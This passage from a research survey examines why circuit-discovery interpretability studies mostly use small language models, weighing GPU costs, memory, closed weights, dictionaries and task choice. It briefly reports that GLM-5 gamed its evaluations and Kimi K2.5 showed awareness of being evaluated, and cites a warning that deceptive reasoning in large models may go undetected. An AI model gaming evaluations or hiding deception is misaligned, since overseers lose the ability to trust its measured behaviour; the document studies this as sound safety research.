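Researchers have now built attribution graphs for models with up to 27 billion parameters. That size is not directly comparable to the size of the models studied with Edge Pruning, because Edge Pruning finds one circuit for a whole task and needs no dictionary.

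### The largest open-weight models

By 2026 several open-weight models had more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, and there is good reason to study them directly. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a tool for working on their internals, cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find this behaviour in smaller models.

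The tool's code is in a UK government repository. It adds probes and steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations) to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly. The developers timed three lie-detection probes on 371 examples, using a cluster with four H100s per machine:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
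| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

A group with 16 to 20 suitable GPUs can therefore read the activations of a trillion-parameter model in minutes. However, this is not circuit discovery. The developers describe their methods as ways to locate or change information in a model without fully understanding how the model processes it. The tool works only on the residual stream. With a small extension, it could probably support patches like those in the belief study, but tracing a circuit through heads and MLPs would need many more access points.

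The last four models in the table are mixtures of experts, which makes circuits harder to define. In each of 58 layers in DeepSeek V3.2, for example, a small network called a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. A researcher who treats every expert as a component has 14,848 components to study instead of 58 MLPs, and most of them are inactive on any given token.

Routing also complicates patching. Suppose the router sends a token to experts A and B on the clean prompt, but to C and D on the corrupted one. Patching an earlier head may make the router switch from C to A, which changes the output abruptly. Attribution patching would miss this switch because the gradient does not capture it. The researcher could hold the routing fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention, but the circuit would not explain why the router sent the token to those experts.

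Circuit work on such models is still possible despite these problems. Xu's studies included the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, and GPT-OSS 20B has a published transcoder. But methods developed on GPT-2 small need new design choices before they can run on the largest open-weight models, even when someone else supplies the GPUs.

### Has shared hardware changed the typical size?

NDIF seems to have made a few large-model studies possible without much changing the typical size of the models studied. The team's 2026 poster, *NDIF*, still says most studies use small models because computing power is limited. The circuit papers from 2025 and 2026 also used mostly small models.

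The 32 papers on NDIF's list are also few compared with the size of the field. Graichen and colleagues found 337 papers on syntax in transformers alone, although these cover several more years than NDIF's list does. Some of the 32 may have used smaller models, which the service has also offered. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows GPT-J 6B and GPT-OSS 20B alongside Llama 3.1 405B.

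NDIF also recommends developing an experiment on a small model locally, then running the same code on a large one remotely. This is sensible because mistakes waste less compute on a small model. Prakash and colleagues worked in a similar way in their belief study, so a survey that counted only each paper's largest model would record it as research on a 405-billion-parameter model.

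## How much of the gap is compute, how much is access, and how much is neither

Most circuit research still uses smaller models even though NDIF provides free access to Llama 3.1 405B, so a hardware shortage can't fully explain the size gap. The six cases also differ in who may see the weights and in what tools exist.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Who studied it | Hardware | Dictionary | What stopped others |
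|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Open | Universities, companies, independent researchers | A laptop or one GPU | Yes | Nothing |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Open | Universities, Google DeepMind | 736 GPU-hours for the Darmstadt study | For some sizes | Slow searches in the larger models |
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 1 to 2 billion | Open | Company and university teams | One GPU with 15 GB for Gemma | Yes | Nothing |
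| Chinchilla 70B | 70 billion | Closed | Google DeepMind | Company machines | None published | Closed weights |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Closed | Anthropic | Company machines | Yes, but private | Closed weights |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Open | A university-led team | NDIF's shared GPUs | None published | Memory, engineering, no dictionary |

The small models have open weights, run on modest hardware and often come with dictionaries, so their popularity doesn't show which of these advantages matters most. Separating the causes requires looking at cases where one advantage is missing.

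### Studied models, open models and closed models

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, so closed weights cannot explain why circuit papers study weaker ones. The remaining gap, between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, is a matter of access, because an outsider could not patch an attention head in Claude even with more GPUs. A university could in theory train an equally capable model, but this is not realistic. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and academia apparently none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

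Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall capability score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks. It finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident.

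The October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another overall score, takes 60% of its weight from private questions or hidden answers. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 points, while the best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, have 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, and its developer had promised to publish the full weights by 4 November. The gap between Claude and the best open model is 12 points if Kimi counts as open and 26 if it does not.

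The models in circuit papers are much further behind. An index for today's best models would be of little use for measuring GPT-2 small, but release dates give a minimum lag. Google released Gemma 2 2B in July 2024, so an open-weight model at least that capable has existed since then. By November 2026, Gemma 2 2B was at least two years and three months behind the best open-weight models. The minimum is seven years and nine months for GPT-2 small and one year and eight months for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model with published transcoders for attribution graphs.

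Even Gemma 3 27B is therefore at least 20 months behind the best open models, which is twice the highest estimate of the lag between open and closed models. Months are a rough measure because progress is not steady, but most of the gap seems to be between models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 405B also dates from July 2024, so even the largest open model in the six cases is well behind the current ones.

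Companies could reduce the access problem without releasing any weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a service like NDIF would be technically feasible for a developer to offer for its own models, since users can run experiments there without holding the weights. But access alone would not guarantee good explanations. Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

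### The cost of patching every head

Suppose a researcher wants to patch every attention head in a model once, on 100 prompts of 100 tokens each. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The total is:

operations = 2 · parameters · tokens · heads · prompts

For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 2 · 405 billion · 100 · 16,128 · 100, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰. The formula leaves out the clean and corrupted runs, which add only two passes per prompt.

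| Model | Heads | Operations | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | about 1 second | under 1 cent |
| 70B model | 5,120 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 hours | $17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 91 hours | $308 |

The times assume 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Times for the two larger models are in GPU-hours because neither model fits on a single GPU. The costs assume $3.39 per hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), on the website of the GPU rental company Akash, gives this as the market median.

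Actual rates vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $2.35 per hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) listed Amazon's rate for capacity booked and paid for in advance at $5.97, though IntuitionLabs has since updated its prices. The highest rate Narahari gives is $12.29. At these rates, patching every head in Llama 3.1 405B would cost between $213 and $1,115.

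Patching code often reaches much less than the assumed 40% of a GPU's maximum speed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took about a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 short prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. If each prompt had about 20 tokens and the test involved one pass through the model, the code ran at roughly 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 3% of one H100's maximum. Larger batches and longer prompts would use the GPU more efficiently.

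| Share of maximum speed | 70B model | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 GPU-hours, $17 | 91 GPU-hours, $308 |
| 10% | 20 GPU-hours, $67 | 363 GPU-hours, $1,230 |
| 3% | 66 GPU-hours, $225 | 1,210 GPU-hours, $4,100 |

Even $4,100 is a small sum for a research project, but the researcher also has to keep the whole model in memory. That takes at least eleven 80 GB cards at 16-bit precision, and in practice probably two machines with eight cards each. Sixteen cards cost about $54 per hour, even when idle. At 40% of maximum speed, they would finish the patching in under six hours. Keeping them for a month while someone writes and debugs the code would cost about $39,000, more than 100 times as much as the patching.

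Storing the weights at 8-bit precision would halve the memory and let the model fit on one eight-card machine, although rounding the weights changes the model slightly. The researcher would still need code that works with a model spread over several cards. Even a researcher with enough money may not find GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026.

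The arithmetic becomes expensive when researchers look at connections between components instead of whole heads. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and CodeLlama 13B has 3.88 million. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of heads, so Llama 3.1 405B would have about 400 million. Patching each connection once on the same 100 prompts, at 40% of maximum speed, would take:

- about 3 minutes for GPT-2 small
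- about 700 GPU-hours, or $2,400, for CodeLlama 13B
- about 2.3 million GPU-hours, or $7.6 million, for Llama 3.1 405B

Attribution patching avoids most of this cost. Dictionaries can cost far more than patching heads. The earlier rough estimate of 123,000 H100-hours for Haiku's dictionary comes to about $417,000 at $3.39 per hour.

The main obstacles to a coarse search of a 405-billion-parameter model are holding the model in memory and making the code work. Computing time is a serious obstacle for fine-grained searches and for training dictionaries.

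### The GPUs that academics have

The most direct evidence on academic hardware comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, April 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use 8 to 16. Most relied on their institution's machines, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and came from social media, Slack channels and word of mouth, but Allen and Taufer still cited the survey in November 2026.

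In the survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster did not support experiments across several machines, so they could not use a model too big for one machine. Some waited two or three days for GPUs. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, and Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most would run more expensive experiments if they could. This is good evidence that academics feel short of computing power, although only 57% of respondents used GPUs for analysing models.

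In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that reported the number of GPUs used, the median was four, and in 2025 only 11.7% used nine or more. Median memory per GPU rose from about 16 GB in 2020 and 2021 to nearly 48 GB in 2025.

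*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs, in papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. But when the team compared authors' survey answers with 140 of the papers, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated, and 15% had used fewer. The figures also leave out researchers who gave up on a project for lack of hardware.

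The two studies differ on how far industry is ahead. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of GPUs between papers with academic and industrial senior authors. Chen and colleagues measured the combined speed of the GPUs, and counted a paper as involving industry if any author worked there. Those papers had 85% more capacity than others on similar topics from the same year and conference series. Companies may use faster GPUs, not just more of them. Still, an 85% difference is small next to a size gap of several hundred times.

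Shared national computing resources help some researchers more than others. In its first two and a half years, the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 teams of researchers and teachers, according to Allen and Taufer. On the national systems they examined, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time between 2014 and 2023.

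Four 48 GB cards hold 192 GB, enough for the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, with some room for activations. From this we can estimate how much of the size gap ordinary academic hardware could close. The table compares three starting points with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling in size counts equally.

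| Starting point | Share of the distance that lies below 70B |
|---|---|
| 1.4B (largest Pythia model in the Darmstadt study) | 60% |
| 7B (OLMoE, the largest model in Xu's studies) | 46% |
| 27B (Gemma 3, the largest with published transcoders) | 26% |

Memory is a good explanation for the part of the gap above 70 billion parameters. Below that, computing power still limits some work. For example, Tigges and colleagues did not have enough computing power to search for circuits at every checkpoint of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models. But lack of hardware doesn't explain why so many simpler studies also stay below 3 billion parameters.

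### Causes other than hardware and access

Company researchers often have both large models and the hardware to run them, but they still study small ones. OpenAI trained tiny sparse models, Google DeepMind tested AtP* on Pythia, and Anthropic developed much of its method on an 18-layer model. Published work may exaggerate this preference, since companies have reasons to keep research on their best models private, but it still shows that hardware and access are not the only causes.

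Task choice is the best-supported explanation for the gap. If researchers pick the smallest model that can do a task, they should use larger models when a task requires them and return to smaller ones once those can do it. Both happened with multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind used Chinchilla 70B because the 7B version could not match answers to letters, and later researchers studied the same ability in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The belief-tracking study also fits this explanation, because its smallest model had 14 billion parameters and the smaller ones the team tried did not do well enough.

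This explanation would be weaker if many studies examined simple tasks in very large models, but few do. Bhaskar and colleagues' study of CodeLlama 13B is a partial exception, since its task, evaluating short true-or-false expressions, may not need 13 billion parameters. They used the model to show that their algorithm could handle a large one. The choice of model also affects the choice of task. Hanna and colleagues wanted a model small enough for compute-heavy methods, and accepted that this meant a simple task.

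Known circuits explain why GPT-2 small is so popular, but not why research on other models also focuses on small ones. Researchers can study a model without a published circuit to check their results against. The Darmstadt group compared its Pythia circuits with each other, and OpenAI's team checked its bracket circuit by using it to predict a mistake.

Benchmarks cannot have started the preference for small models, which is years older than MIB, released in 2025, but they may help preserve it. Adding a 70-billion-parameter model to MIB, with published scores for the existing methods, could test this. If developers of new methods still submitted results only for the small models, something other than the benchmark's choice of models would be holding them back.

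Tools affect which small model people use. Neuronpedia's users quickly built thousands of attribution graphs on the few models it offered. But most studies of heads and MLPs also use small models, even though they need no dictionary. Patching software doesn't prevent these studies from using larger models either, at least up to 8 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested four patching libraries on Llama 3.1 8B, and all four ran at about the same speed.

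Google DeepMind's release of transcoders for Gemma 3 27B in December 2025 will help test how much access limits research on circuits made of features. If missing dictionaries were the main obstacle, papers that trace circuits in the 27-billion-parameter model should follow. If researchers mostly stay with the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions, memory, reading time or habit probably matters more.

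Larger models tend to have larger circuits, which take longer to read. If reading time were the main limit on model size, studies that need little reading should use much larger models. Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of circuits automatically, yet the larger of their two models had only about a billion parameters. Computing time was a more likely limit, because their work needed hundreds of searches. Reading time matters more after a search has succeeded, when someone has to work out what the connections do.

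Researchers also gain little recognition from using more hardware. Across language-processing research, Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84% to 90% of all capacity but only 27% to 32% of citations. Papers with ten times the capacity ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. This is a correlation, and the study did not look at circuit papers separately. If the pattern holds for them, a researcher who can answer a question with GPT-2 small has little professional reason to use a 70-billion-parameter model.

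### Are small models the right choice?

The argument for small models is that they allow better experiments. A team can repeat a search many times, vary the prompts, and test the same task at several model sizes or stages of training. Circuits can change with the prompts or the search method, so a single search in a huge model would not show how stable its circuit was. Other researchers can also repeat the work on a small model without special access.

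Small models are also becoming more capable. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that studying compact models that perform well for their size may help address the research gap. The multiple-choice results support this.

Researchers who rely on small models may mistake what is true of those models for what is true of all models. Anthropic's smaller model, for example, would have given the wrong impression of how Haiku handles different languages. Abilities that small models lack are a harder problem, because researchers can't study them in those models at all. Barez and colleagues warn that larger models may develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace, and that deceptive behaviour may go undetected as a result.

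If researchers study only behaviours with short, easily marked answers, they may also overestimate how well circuit discovery would explain planning or deception. But not all results from small models have been favourable, since even the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small turned out to be incomplete.

Small models are therefore good for testing methods and for studying abilities they share with large models, but not for supporting claims about abilities they lack. In intermediate cases, researchers can develop a hypothesis in a small model and test it in a large one, which takes far less computation than a full search. Lieberum and colleagues narrowed their search in Chinchilla to 45 components before patching anything. Patching 45 components in Llama 3.1 405B, on 100 prompts of 100 tokens, would take about 15 GPU-minutes at 40% of maximum speed, or three and a half GPU-hours at 3%.
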